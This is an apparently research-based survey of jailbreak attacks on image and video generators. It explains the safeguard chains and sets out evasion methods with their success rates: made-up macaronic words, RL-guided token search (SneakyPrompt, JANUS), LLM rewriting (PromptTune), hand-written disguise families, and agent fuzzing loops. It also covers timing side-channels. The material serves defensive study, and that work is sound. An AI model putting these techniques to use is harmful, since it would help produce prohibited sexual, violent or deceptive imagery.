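# Jailbreaking image and video generators: evading safety filters and recovering erased concepts

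## How image and video generators work and where their safeguards sit

An image generator is a program that turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. A video generator turns a prompt into video. Well-known image generators include the models inside OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, the subscription service Midjourney, and Stable Diffusion, which anyone can download. Users of OpenAI's services make 4 billion images a week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

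Developers restrict what their image and video generators may produce. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) sets out Google's policies for Gemini, which prohibit child sexual abuse material, sexually explicit content, hate speech, harassment and dangerous content such as the promotion of suicide. Developers also commonly prohibit deceptive pictures of real people and copies of protected characters. They enforce these rules with safeguards inside and around the generator. A jailbreak is an input that makes a safeguarded system produce what its rules forbid. Researchers study jailbreaks to learn which safeguards work and why others fail.

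### One generation, step by step

Many image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. The first version of Stable Diffusion, released in 2022, is a convenient example because researchers can inspect every part of it.

The prompt goes first to a text encoder, a network that turns words into vectors (lists of numbers) that steer the rest of the process. Stable Diffusion took its text encoder from CLIP, a pair of networks, one for text and one for images, that OpenAI released in 2021. OpenAI trained the pair on 400 million captioned pictures so that the vectors, called embeddings, of a picture and its own caption point in nearly the same direction, while those of mismatched pictures and captions point apart. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the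 same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. Because text and images share one space, developers can also use CLIP for filtering, by comparing the embedding of a prompt or finished picture with that of a forbidden idea.

Next the program draws a grid of random numbers. For a picture of 512 by 512 pixels, Stable Diffusion uses a compressed grid of 64 by 64 cells with four numbers in each. The same prompt gives a different picture with each random draw, so it may produce something harmless on one attempt and something prohibited on the next. A denoising network takes in the noisy grid, the step number and the prompt's vectors, and predicts the noise in the grid. The program removes part of that noise, then repeats the prediction and removal, typically for 20 to 50 steps in total. A decoder then expands the cleaned grid into pixels.

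The denoising network learns this from captioned pictures. In training, the developer takes a picture x₀, picks a step t at random, and mixes in random noise ε:

xₜ = √aₜ · x₀ + √(1 − aₜ) · ε

Here aₜ is a number that falls from almost 1 (nearly all picture) to almost 0 (nearly all noise) as t grows. The network sees xₜ, the step t and the caption's vectors c, and produces its estimate of the noise, ε̂(xₜ, t, c). Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of

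‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖²

over all pictures, steps and draws of noise. Nothing in this objective separates permitted pictures from prohibited ones. The network learns to draw whatever its training pictures contained, under whatever captions they carried.

A network trained this way follows prompts only loosely, so generators add guidance, a step that pushes each prediction towards the prompt. During training the developer blanks out a small share of the captions, which teaches the same network to predict noise with and without a prompt. At each denoising step the program then computes both predictions and combines them:

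guided prediction = promptless + w × (prompted − promptless)

The number w is the guidance scale. Suppose that for one number in the grid, the prediction is 0.2 without the prompt and 0.8 with it, and the scale is 7.5. The result is 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 4.7, far above either prediction. Guidance therefore exaggerates whatever the prompt's vectors contribute. It uses only the vectors, not the words, so an innocent-looking prompt whose vectors lie near a forbidden concept will pull the picture towards that concept just as an explicit prompt would.

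Video generators usually denoise a whole block of frames together, with extra connections between frames that keep objects and motion consistent. In generators built into chat models, a language model uses the whole conversation to write a prompt for an image model or to produce the image itself.

### The safeguards in order

A developer can intervene at six points, two of which come before anyone types a prompt. Training-data filtering removes unwanted pictures from the training set so the model is less likely to learn them. Concept erasure changes a trained generator, or how it is run, to stop it from producing a chosen concept, such as nudity or a living artist's style.

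The next three safeguards each act on a single request. If users reach the generator through a chat model, the chat model can refuse. A prompt filter checks the text before generation starts, using a list of banned words, a trained classifier, or a comparison of embeddings. A safety checker is a classifier that inspects the finished image or video and blocks it if it looks prohibited. The one shipped with Stable Diffusion compares the image's CLIP embedding with those of a fixed set of forbidden concepts. Account monitoring looks across many requests from one user and can lead to suspension.

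Developers of closed services describe their safeguards in system cards or model cards, which are published alongside a model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, the company filters its training data with safety classifiers. A language model checks each request against policy and refuses those that fail. A separate "safety reasoning model", trained to reason about what a prompt is for, then inspects the text and any pictures the user has uploaded, and later inspects the output before the user sees it. This model also looks for dangerous biological content, since the image models can now render long passages of text inside a picture. OpenAI mentions suspending accounts only for biological misuse. For other prohibited content, it refers more loosely to online and offline "monitoring and enforcement".

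OpenAI also published failure rates. It wrote prompts designed to elicit prohibited images and ran them through the full system. The figures below are for GPT-Image-2.5-Sunburst, one of the two models in that release.

| Type of prohibited content | Harmless image | Request or image blocked | Prohibited image shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% |
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% |
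| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% |

The last column is close to what researchers call an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that pass the safeguards and yield the prohibited content. The other two columns show how the system handled the remaining requests. For political content, it mostly turned bad requests into harmless pictures, which left few to block. For sexual content it seldom did this, so it relied almost entirely on blocking. The blocks missed about 0.6% of the sexual requests that did not end in a harmless picture. For wrongdoing, they missed about 22% of such requests, though the sample was small.

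OpenAI labelled the results in the table automatically and warns that the labels may contain errors. Its prompts were deliberately hard, so Sunburst's 1.09% rate doesn't estimate how often ordinary use produces prohibited images. The test set was also fixed, whereas a real attacker changes the prompt after each refusal and tries again. If each new prompt had an independent 1.09% chance of producing a prohibited image, a hundred attempts would have about a two in three chance of producing at least one. Sunburst's rate was lower than the 1.64% of the preceding model, ChatGPT Images 2.0, but OpenAI did not find the difference statistically significant.

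Safeguards also fail outside such tests. According to the security company Malwarebytes, the AI-security firm Mindgard reported a case to OpenAI in May 2026 in which ChatGPT's image filters failed and the service returned pictures of a dead woman. OpenAI told the BBC that it uses multiple safeguards against this, and one case does not show how often they fail.

Google discloses less. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, Google DeepMind lists dataset filtering, "conditional pre-training" (usually labelling training data by quality or safety so that developers can steer the model towards the better part), further training on human and automated feedback, and product-level safety filtering. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) gives the same list. Neither document gives the order in which the filters run or how often they fail, so outsiders cannot compare Google's chain with OpenAI's.

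Image generators are also adding steps before generation begins. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a "thinking mode" in which the system reasons about a request, searches the web and can make several images from one prompt. The text that guides the generator may then differ substantially from what the user typed, and a check on the user's words alone would miss the difference.

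### Inferring DALL·E's filters from response times

Outsiders can sometimes work out a generator's chain of safeguards even when its developer has not described it. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) did this for DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3, two earlier OpenAI generators, mainly by timing their responses. Checking a prompt against a word list takes a fraction of a second, while generating an image takes many seconds. A very fast refusal therefore suggests a simple check on the text, and a refusal that arrives after the time needed to generate an image suggests a check on the image.

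The team translated 42 adversarial prompts based on earlier research into 27 languages and added three alternative opening phrases, which gave 3,402 prompts. In preliminary tests that needed no timing, they sent 84 prompts to both systems. DALL·E 3 refused 11 that DALL·E 2 accepted and accepted 8 that DALL·E 2 refused. That alone does not prove the filters differ, because a language model rewrites every prompt before DALL·E 3 draws it, and the rewriting might have removed whatever the older filter would have caught. So the team took 100 of the most toxic rewritten prompts that DALL·E 3 had accepted and gave them to DALL·E 2. It refused 23, so OpenAI had evidently not carried the old filter over unchanged.

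The researchers also checked whether DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3 used OpenAI's Moderation API, a public text classifier. DALL·E 3 produced images for 19 prompts that the classifier flagged, so they concluded that the classifier played no part in its refusals. They drew the same conclusion about DALL·E 2 from a single prompt, which is weak evidence.

The timing test on DALL·E 2 used 25 words and names that the system always refused, along with a misspelled version of each. The test alternated between the two versions several times and measured the median response time. DALL·E 2 refused every correctly spelled word within 0.25 seconds. It also refused every misspelled one, but later and after more variable delays. This suggests that the misspelled words passed a blocklist and were then caught by a slower check, perhaps one that compares embeddings.

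DALL·E 3's fastest refusal took 1.07 seconds, against 0.14 for DALL·E 2. Most DALL·E 3 refusals came within five seconds, but a small second cluster appeared at about 12.5 seconds, just after the most common time for a successful image. DALL·E 3 also sometimes refused a prompt and then accepted the identical one. The team inferred from the 1.07-second minimum and the inconsistent refusals that prompt rewriting, which involves some randomness, happens before the main text filter runs.

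A leak in ChatGPT's web interface let them check this more directly. The interface sent the rewritten prompt to the user's browser as the language model produced it, without displaying it, so the researchers could time the rewriting and the image generation separately. In 362 runs with harmless prompts, a 4.8-second cutoff separated the two stages with only five errors. Among 40 error messages they then collected, "content policy" refusals came before the cutoff, and a vaguer message about a problem during image generation always came after it. OpenAI acknowledged the leak when the researchers reported it.

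Villa and colleagues inferred that DALL·E 3 has a chain of four filters. The language model that rewrites the prompt can refuse it, a text filter checks the rewritten prompt, another filter compares the prompt's embedding with those of known harmful content, and an image classifier inspects the result. DALL·E 2 did not rewrite prompts, so it lacked the first filter. There is good evidence that early and late checks exist, but weaker evidence of what each one does. The embedding check is inferred more from earlier research than from the timing measurements.

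They also found that the rewriting acts as a safeguard, softening harsh prompts without refusing any. They scored the prompts before and after rewriting with the Moderation API, which rates text on 11 types of harm, and used the length of the score vector to measure overall toxicity. Among 33 accepted English prompts, median toxicity fell by about 84%.

The language model can only soften a request it understands. Prompts in some languages with little training data passed more often, and Yiddish prompts led to more than 2.3 times as many harmful images as English ones. The model was also instructed not to name public figures, but it left the name in when a sentence said the person shown was *not* that figure. The generator then drew the figure, because the word "not" barely changes CLIP's encoding of a sentence. In a public CLIP model, the team measured a cosine similarity of about 0.96 between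 two sentences that differed only in that word.

The time a service takes to refuse a prompt also helps an attacker. A slower refusal suggests that the prompt got past more of the filters, so an automated search can tell whether it is getting closer to evading them, which a yes-or-no answer alone would not show. Random delays would not hide this for long, because the shortest times over many repeated requests still reveal the order of the checks. The researchers proposed instead that a service delay each refusal to match a time drawn from its record of successful generations, so that refusals and successes take equally long.

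DALL·E 3 is no longer OpenAI's current generator, so the exact timings matter little now. But the inferred order of its safeguards resembles the one OpenAI later described for ChatGPT Images 2.5, in which a language model can first refuse the request, followed by a check on the inputs and then a check on the picture.

### What an attacker can reach

Researchers sort attacks by how much of the system the attacker can see. A black-box attacker sees only inputs and outputs, which for a hosted service means prompts, images and refusals, plus any side information such as response times. Each attempt uses up money or quota and leaves a record that the company can examine. Black-box attackers often prepare on a surrogate model, a public model that resembles the closed one, and then try the results on the real target. The team called the ChatGPT experiment "gray-box" because the leak exposed part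 of the process that users should not have seen.

A white-box attacker can read the model's weights and so can calculate how a small change in the input alters the output. This makes the search for a working input far more efficient than trial and error. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model, one whose parameters are public, has this access.

The prompt filter and safety checker are separate programs from the generator, so the owner of a downloaded copy can switch them off without attacking anything. A private computer also has no account monitoring. Only training-data filtering and concept erasure remain, because their effects are in the weights, but the owner can retrain the weights.

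## Nonsense words and automated search for prompts that pass the filter

A black-box attacker has to get past the prompt filter, which processes the text separately from the generator. A string that matches nothing on the filter's list can therefore still steer the generator towards a particular picture. In 2022 two researchers at the University of Texas at Austin reported strings of this kind that looked like gibberish.

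### The "hidden vocabulary" of DALL·E 2

Daras and Dimakis (2022), in *Discovering the Hidden Vocabulary of DALLE-2*, started from a known weakness of OpenAI's DALL·E 2, its inability to spell. When they asked it for two farmers talking about vegetables, with subtitles, it produced nonsense subtitles. They then used the nonsense as a new prompt. One string, "Apoploe vesrreaitais", produced pictures of birds. Another produced vegetables, and a third, from a repeat of the experiment, produced bugs.

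Daras and Dimakis gave few numbers on how consistent the effect was. The bird string was the most reliable and kept producing flying animals across artistic styles, though these were sometimes insects. The bug string worked in about half the images, and the rest mostly showed other animals. An English sentence in which the bird string was "eating" the bug string sometimes produced birds eating bugs. Other strings gave unrelated pictures, and they said that finding robust ones took a lot of experimentation. They warned that such strings might get past text filters but did not test this.

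The claim spread on Twitter and drew objections within days. Benjamin Hilton, a research analyst, repeated one of the experiments, in which a request for two whales discussing food had yielded a string that produced images of seafood when used as a prompt. He needed several attempts to get any legible text, and it looked like a garbled "whales". He concluded that Daras had been lucky (Felton, 2022, *Text To Image AI Has Created Its Own Secret Language, Researcher Claims*). Hilton also found that adding a phrase such as "3D render" changed what some strings produced. His best guess, quoted in Analytics India Magazine, was "random chance". But he conceded that the bird string returned birds every time.

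Joscha Bach (2022) also accepted the bird result, but he called its connection to the writing in DALL·E 2's pictures spurious. He argued that the generator pieces together letters and parts of letters and gives different "secret words" on every run, so the strings are random. The Conversation's *Do AI systems really have their own secret language* added that few people had access to DALL·E 2 and that the pictures on Twitter were hand-picked. DALL·E 2 also couldn't reject a meaningless prompt and always drew something, so a coherent picture from a gibberish prompt is weak evidence of a secret language.

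These are good arguments against calling the strings a language. They matter less for safety, because an attacker needs only one meaningless string that reliably produces a prohibited concept. Even Hilton agreed that the bird string was reliable.

### Word fragments

The likely explanation is how the text encoder receives a prompt. A tokenizer first cuts the text into fragments from a fixed list. CLIP's list has about 49,000 entries, which OpenAI built by repeatedly merging letters and groups of letters that often occur side by side. The tokenizer keeps a common word whole and splits a rare one into several fragments. It can split any string of letters this way, so no input counts as unknown. CLIP learned a vector for each fragment from the captions that contained it, and captions collected from the web include several languages and scientific names.

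Millière (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Image Generation With Made-Up Words*, noticed that the bird string shares opening fragments with *Apodidae* and *Ploceidae*, the Latin names of the swift and weaver families. That would explain part of the effect, but probably not all of it. The Conversation noted that removing single characters from the gibberish words spoiled the pictures in very specific ways, and concluded that none of the proposed explanations was complete.

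If word fragments carry the meaning, an attacker can choose them deliberately instead of waiting for the generator to produce them. One of Millière's two methods, macaronic prompting, joins pieces of the words for one thing in several languages, such as German, Italian, French and Spanish, into a new word. The result would look like gibberish to most readers, but DALL·E 2 consistently drew the intended subject, from lizards and cliffs to firefighters and exasperation. The pieces did not have to match the way the tokenizer splits the word, and several made-up words also worked together in an English sentence.

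Millière's second method, evocative prompting, doesn't need pieces of real words. The invented word only has to look like a certain kind of word. Invented Latin species names produced images of organisms, and invented German or Italian place names produced typical village scenes. Millière considered this method the lesser threat because it offers no principled way to target a specific image.

Millière also tried some of the macaronic words on DALL·E mini, an unrelated public model with a different architecture, training set and tokenizer. Many worked there too, but others produced the wrong subject. A word that gave butterflies on DALL·E 2 gave mushrooms on DALL·E mini, and one for birds gave houses. Millière suggested that the second word looked French overall, so DALL·E mini may have responded with French architecture. He presented sample pictures but no success rates, and his subjects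 were harmless, so the work shows a mechanism but doesn't measure how well it evades a filter.

Simple misspelling is a weaker trick, and it never got past DALL·E 2 in the timing test by Villa and colleagues.

### MacPrompt

*MacPrompt* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) automated the macaronic method and aimed it at prohibited content. A language model translates each sensitive word into dozens of languages, and test pictures show which translations still evoke the concept. The program cuts pieces out of the best translations and joins them into a substitute word. A detector for nudity or violence scores the resulting pictures, and the program adjusts the cuts and the order of the pieces to raise the score. It needs no access to the generator's weights.

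The abstract reports success rates as high as 92% for sexual content and 90% for violence. Both figures are ASR-5 scores, which count a prompt as successful if at least one of five images shows the prohibited content. Each comes from a single target, a version of Stable Diffusion that other researchers had modified by concept erasure. In the same two tests, a single image succeeded 54% and 49% of the time, which is still a serious failure for models meant to be unable to produce such content. Across the unmodified Stable Diffusion 2.1 and nine protected versions, single-image rates ranged from 8% to 62%.

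The abstract also reports a similarity of up to 0.96 to "the original harmful inputs". In the results, 0.96 is the similarity between a request for a cat and the picture that the substitute word produced. The corresponding scores for sexual and violent requests were 0.56 and 0.59. The altered texts themselves had similarities of 0.88 and 0.86 to the originals.

MacPrompt passed a keyword list every time, a classifier of the prompt's embedding about 80% of the time, and a text classifier 70% of the time for sexual prompts and 98% for violent ones. Other attacks, which used ordinary words, did as well or better against some of these filters. MacPrompt had a clearer advantage in the images the generator then produced. Ye and colleagues also reported success rates of 65% on DALL·E 3 and 96% on Doubao, ByteDance's assistant.

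### SneakyPrompt: search by trial and reward

MacPrompt searches only among pieces of translated words. An earlier method, *SneakyPrompt* (Yang, Hui and colleagues, 2023), searches much more widely, over combinations of tokens from CLIP's entire vocabulary. It treats the filter as a boundary in embedding space. Any prohibited request has a neighbourhood of prompts that would produce much the same picture. If the filter's boundary cuts through that neighbourhood, some of those prompts are on the permitted side, and the attacker only has to find one. The paper appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024 and became a standard baseline for later attacks.

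The search uses reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries actions and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The agent replaces the sensitive words in a blocked prompt with combinations of fragments and sends the new prompt to the generator. It then receives one of two rewards:

- if the service returns an image: the cosine similarity between the image's embedding and that of the original request
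- if the service blocks the attempt: −q / (10Q), where q is the number of the current attempt and Q is the maximum allowed

The first reward keeps the picture close to what the attacker wanted. Without it, the agent could pass the filter with a harmless prompt. The second is a penalty that starts near zero and grows to −0.1, so blocked attempts are penalized more heavily as the search goes on. The agent updates its choices and tries again until the similarity is high enough or it runs out of attempts. The attacker computes the similarity with a public CLIP model on their own machine, and the search passed Stable Diffusion's checks just as often when that model differed from the target's text encoder.

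Yang and colleagues tested the program on 200 prohibited prompts they had written with ChatGPT. They ran it against six filters attached to Stable Diffusion and against DALL·E 2 with OpenAI's own safeguards. "Passed" in the table means the prompt got through and the picture kept the requested content. "Passed on reuse" means the same prompt worked again with new random noise.

| Filter | Passed | Passed on reuse | Average queries |
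|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
| Text classifier | 78.8% | 100% | 19.7 |
| Stable Diffusion's own safety checker | 100% | 69.4% | 9.5 |
| Image classifier | 100% | 71.5% | 17.2 |
| Classifier of the image's CLIP embedding | 100% | 69.7% | 22.3 |
| Cat and dog image classifier (harmless test) | 99.4% | 59.3% | 17.3 |
| DALL·E 2's safeguards | 57.2% | 100% | 24.5 |

The attack succeeded 96.37% of the time on average across the six Stable Diffusion filters, using an average of 14.68 queries. The reward accounts for much of this efficiency. Against Stable Diffusion's own safety checker, trying combinations without guidance also succeeded every time but took 1,094 queries on average, compared with 9.5 with the agent. The images also stayed close to the request, with an average similarity of 0.267 to 0.291 depending on the filter, compared with 0.298 for the same requests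 with no filter.

The reuse column reflects a difference between text and image checks. A text filter gives the same verdict on the same prompt each time, so a prompt that passes once keeps passing until the developer changes the filter. An image check judges a new picture each time, and some of those pictures fail. DALL·E 2's 100% in this column fits a text filter, as do the early refusals that Villa and colleagues later timed on that system.

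Yang and colleagues also concluded that larger filters are more robust, but their data support this weakly. The text classifier, the largest at 67 million parameters, was the hardest of the six filters to pass, but it was also the only trained classifier of text. Among the image checks, the classifier of CLIP embeddings had a tenth as many parameters as the ordinary image classifier but took more queries to pass.

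All these figures describe 2023 systems. On newer generators the same program does far worse, as later comparisons show.

### JANUS and PromptTune

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *JANUS*, changed what the search adjusts. Where SneakyPrompt looks for one good prompt at a time, JANUS learns a probability distribution from which to draw prompts. It starts with two versions of the request, the original and a copy without the explicit words. Around each version it builds a distribution of fragment strings whose embeddings stay close to that version, and it then mixes the two:

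p = α · N(original) + (1 − α) · N(clean)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how often a draw comes from the neighbourhood of the explicit version. The text filter stops most draws when α is near 1 because they are explicit, while more draws pass when α is near 0 but their pictures tend to be harmless. JANUS balances the two by reinforcement learning, with a reward of zero for a blocked draw and a nudity detector's score for the picture from a draw that passes. A further term rewards variety among the strings. JANUS learns only α at this stage, so it needs no large language model.

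The comparison used 200 explicit prompts that people had written for Civitai, a site for sharing image models and prompts, with ten altered versions of each. The measure was ASR-8, the share of altered prompts for which at least one of eight images passed the safeguards and counted as prohibited.

| Generator | SneakyPrompt | Best other earlier attack | JANUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 18.49% | 24.26% | 58.20% |
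| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo | 11.24% | 25.30% | 43.15% |
| DALL·E 3 | 0.72% | 2.13% | 3.39% |
| Midjourney | 1.73% | 2.07% | 2.59% |

Zheng and colleagues ran the two Stable Diffusion models with a public text classifier checking prompts and Stable Diffusion's safety checker checking images. Most of JANUS's gain came at the text classifier, which let through 94.25% of its prompts and no more than 37% of any other attack's. Both halves of the method seem to matter. On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, ASR-8 fell from 44.5% to 26.9% when they used one distribution instead of two, and to 32.3% when they used a fixed reward for passing, regardless of how explicit the image was.

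JANUS has almost no lead on the commercial services. If each attack sent all 2,000 altered prompts to Midjourney, JANUS beat the runner-up by about ten prompts. The DALL·E 3 figure is also uncertain, since the paper reports 3.39% for the full method but 1.39% in its test of the components. DALL·E 3 rewrites prompts, which may partly explain the low rates there, since the string the search found probably never reaches the generator intact.

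MacPrompt's 65% on DALL·E 3 seems to conflict with these numbers, but the two studies used different prompts, judges of success and numbers of attempts, and OpenAI may have changed the service in between. Neither figure is a general failure rate for DALL·E 3.

Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, moved most of the search to a training phase. Their program, PromptTune, has an open language model write two disguised versions of a prohibited prompt and sends both to a safeguarded generator. A CLIP-based judge scores how well each picture matches the original request. If at least one version succeeds, the better one becomes the preferred example. Using 66,000 prohibited prompts, the researchers trained the language model on these pairs by direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred answers more likely and rejected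 ones less likely. After training, the model rewrites a new request in one attempt, without querying the generator again.

Training the language model raised the share of its rewrites that passed the hardest filter in the test, a text classifier, from 23–29% to 70–83%, depending on the set of prompts. Starting SneakyPrompt, the older search, from PromptTune's output cut the number of queries in 14 of 15 tests and raised the pass rate against the text classifier from 46–88% to at least 96%. These pass rates count any prompt that got through, whether or not the picture was prohibited. The image filter also let 18–53% of the original prompts through with no attack.

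PromptTune's output is readable English, while SneakyPrompt and MacPrompt insert strings that no dictionary contains. A defender can look for such strings directly.

### Detecting unnatural text

The usual measure of how odd a text is comes from language models. Such a model assigns each fragment a probability, given the fragments before it. Averaging these over a text of n fragments gives its perplexity:

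perplexity = exp( −(1/n) · Σ ln pᵢ )

If every fragment had a probability of 1 in 20, the perplexity would be 20. For a string of random fragments, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000, it would be 10,000. A filter could refuse any prompt above some perplexity threshold, whatever its subject, without needing a list of forbidden ideas.

Two comparisons suggest that gibberish is easy to catch when nobody has tuned it against the filter, though neither used perplexity. Jiang and colleagues tested two older attacks, Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion, which prepare strings on a surrogate text encoder. The text classifier let through 10% to 15% of the original explicit prompts, but none of Ring-A-Bell's versions and at most 5% of MMA-Diffusion's. They attributed the higher detection rate to the prompts being unreadable. Zheng and colleagues got a similar pass rate for MMA-Diffusion, 7.65%, with another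 text classifier. However, both classifiers learned to recognise explicit text rather than nonsense, and may have reacted to suggestive fragments left in the strings, so these results support a check on naturalness only indirectly.

The same kind of classifier does much worse when the attacker can search for prompts that get past it. SneakyPrompt got past one such classifier 78.8% of the time, and JANUS, which starts from random strings, got past another 94.25% of the time.

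A perplexity filter would also have trouble with attacks that change a single word. If 27 of a prompt's 30 fragments have a probability of 1 in 20, and the three that form a made-up word have a probability of 1 in 10,000, the prompt's perplexity is only about 37, compared with 20 if every fragment had a probability of 1 in 20. An unusual surname would raise it about as much. Judging each word separately avoids this averaging. Yang and colleagues proposed comparing each fragment's embedding with forbidden concepts, or refusing any word that isn't in a dictionary. They called the second check naive but simple, and thought it would stop the strings their program produced.

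Refusing unknown words inconveniences ordinary users. Millière wrote that a filter that accepts only words from a comprehensive multilingual list would block all made-up words, but also many proper names and typing errors. People who use image generators have more reasons than most to type unusual words, because they name fictional characters, small towns, brands and obscure artists. They also often write lists of style terms instead of sentences. Speakers of languages with little training data would probably be affected more, because a language model assigns a low probability even to their correct sentences.

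At OpenAI's volume of 4 billion images a week, a filter that wrongly refused one in a thousand would block about 4 million. A service could reduce the harm by asking users to rephrase or by sending odd prompts to a slower, more careful check. Millière suggested examining the picture instead of the prompt, either with an image classifier or by converting the picture back into words and checking those against a blocklist.

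Attackers can adapt to checks for improbable text. Yang and colleagues expected that later searches could require the substitutes to be real words. A search program could also reward low perplexity, which would favour strings that look natural. PromptTune already produces rewrites without odd strings, so such a check would find little to flag in them.

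## Rewriting prompts in ordinary language

Like PromptTune, many newer attacks produce prompts that a person could have written. In *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2024) favored such prompts because perplexity checks easily catch the strings that SneakyPrompt and Ring-A-Bell produce, and because most commercial generators are black boxes, which makes attacks that need the model's weights impractical. A plain sentence is probably also more likely than an odd string to survive in services that rewrite prompts, such as DALL·E 3.

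### Rewriting by hand

The simplest way to disguise a prompt is to reword it by hand, without software. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, a study led from the University of Nottingham, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) sorted hand-written disguises into five families. They made 150 attempts per family against each of four commercial systems: Google's Gemini, OpenAI's Sora, xAI's Grok and Alibaba's Qwen. They also tested the families on Stable Diffusion 1.4 (the results table labels it 1.5), where they could compare them with automated attacks. The last column gives ASR-4, averaged over three automated image checkers.

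| Family | Disguise | Success on the four services | Stable Diffusion, ASR-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material substitution | Describes a figure as an object made of some harmless material | 69–74% | 71.50% |
| Artistic reframing | Refers to famous artworks or historical imagery | 60–69% | 50.25% |
| Ambiguous action | Puts a threatening element into an innocent story | 59–63% | 48.05% |
| Pseudo-educational framing | Imitates a medical or instructional poster | 50–57% | 47.91% |
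| Lifestyle aesthetic | Buries the sensitive element in a long description of fashion or a subculture | 49–54% | 35.54% |

The best automated attack in the comparison, PLA-T5, reached 86.56% on Stable Diffusion, and SneakyPrompt, a well-known search program, reached 37.89%. By these numbers, someone with no technical skill can do better than SneakyPrompt and come within 15 points of PLA-T5.

The study's printed averages for the five families don't match the three scores they are based on. The average for material substitution should be 71.64%, a trivial difference, but the lifestyle average should be about 45.5%, ten points above the printed figure. Four of the twenty rates for the commercial services also don't correspond to a whole number of successes in 150 attempts. With samples of that size, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the results are not precise enough to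 rank the four services on material substitution.

A larger doubt is what counted as a success, which Mustafa and colleagues judged using existing safety checkers and their own inspection of the pictures. Their leading family tends to produce pictures that look like sculptures. A service's rules may well allow a realistic sculpture of an unclothed figure, so some of the 69–74% may be permitted pictures. The study still shows that services that refuse a blunt request will often draw something close to it when the wording changes.

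### Fixed recipes for a language model

Two earlier attacks had a language model rewrite prompts by a fixed procedure. In the Divide-and-Conquer attack, by Yimo Deng and Huangxun Chen, the model splits a prohibited scene into separate, harmless-sounding descriptions of its elements, which the generator recombines. Dong and colleagues used it as a baseline and argue that the fixed way of splitting limits what the attack can explore and makes it hard to get past filters.

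Perception-Guided Jailbreak, published by Yihao Huang and colleagues in 2024, replaces a forbidden word with a phrase for something that looks similar but means something else. The phrase can pass a text filter because its meaning is harmless, but the resulting image still looks like the forbidden content. Huang and colleagues reported 100% success on an open model. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company White Circle, repeated the test and found 96% success on an open model and 0% on DALL·E 3.

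### The agent loop

An agent loop, unlike a fixed recipe, changes its prompts when the service refuses. A language model writes a prompt, and the target returns a picture or a refusal. A vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, evaluates the result, and the program stores the outcome to guide the next prompt.

Dong and colleagues built an early example, first called Atlas and later JailFuzzer, after fuzzing, a way of testing software by feeding it altered inputs until something breaks. JailFuzzer starts from a pool of prohibited prompts and works on each in turn. A vision-language model compares the returned picture with the prompt to decide whether the filter blocked it. If the prompt was blocked, the model looks up the most similar prompts that succeeded earlier, writes down why they might have worked, and uses those notes to draft several new versions. If the prompt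 got through, a CLIP model measures whether the picture still resembles the original request. When the resemblance is too weak, the vision-language model drafts versions meant to restore it.

A second language model then scores the drafts, acting as the safety filter and using earlier successes and refusals as examples. Only the highest-scoring draft is sent to the target, which saves queries. JailFuzzer tries each prompt a few times, sets aside the ones that fail, and returns to them once its memory has grown.

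Dong and colleagues tested JailFuzzer on three versions of Stable Diffusion, using the same 200 prohibited prompts and the same kinds of filter as Yang and colleagues. On version 1.4, it got past the model's own safety checker every time, with an average of 7 queries. The text classifier was again the hardest filter. JailFuzzer got past it 88.3% of the time with an average of 15.5 queries, a somewhat higher success rate with somewhat fewer queries than SneakyPrompt. Across the setups, most filters let through close to 100% of the prompts after an average of 4.6 queries. Dong and colleagues also reported getting past DALL·E 3, using half of the prompts to save money.

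These tests counted a "bypass" whenever the system returned an image whose CLIP similarity to the original request exceeded 0.26. Nobody had to confirm that the image was prohibited. An inoffensive image that showed the requested people and setting could pass, so the figures measure evasion of the filter better than they measure harm.

Dong and colleagues built the loop from open models with 13 billion parameters because stronger models such as GPT-4 had safeguards that kept them from handling sensitive prompts. This limited attackers in 2024, but White Circle's researchers later avoided the problem by using an open-weight language model that someone had already modified to stop refusing requests.

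### Retesting the loops on current services

Later iterative methods also trained the model that rewrites the prompts. In *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) had a vision-language model analyse each prompt with its picture and rewrite the prompt accordingly. They reported a success rate of 85.71% on DALL·E 3. In *Red-Teaming Text-to-Image Systems by Rule-based Preference Modeling*, Cao, Miao and colleagues (2025) designed RPG-RT for services whose defences are unknown, and reported a success rate of 31.33% on DALL·E 3.

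Kharlapenko and colleagues tried to reproduce such results and mostly could not. They first tested ways of judging whether an attack had succeeded. Team members rated about 1,300 generated images as no violation, borderline or explicit, and counted only the explicit ones as violations. They then wrote strict criteria for each type of content, gave them to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and compared its scores with the human ratings. For nudity in DALL·E 3 images, 67% of the images Gemini flagged were real violations, and it found 70% of all violations. NudeNet, a detector used in many earlier studies, was just as precise but found only 8%.

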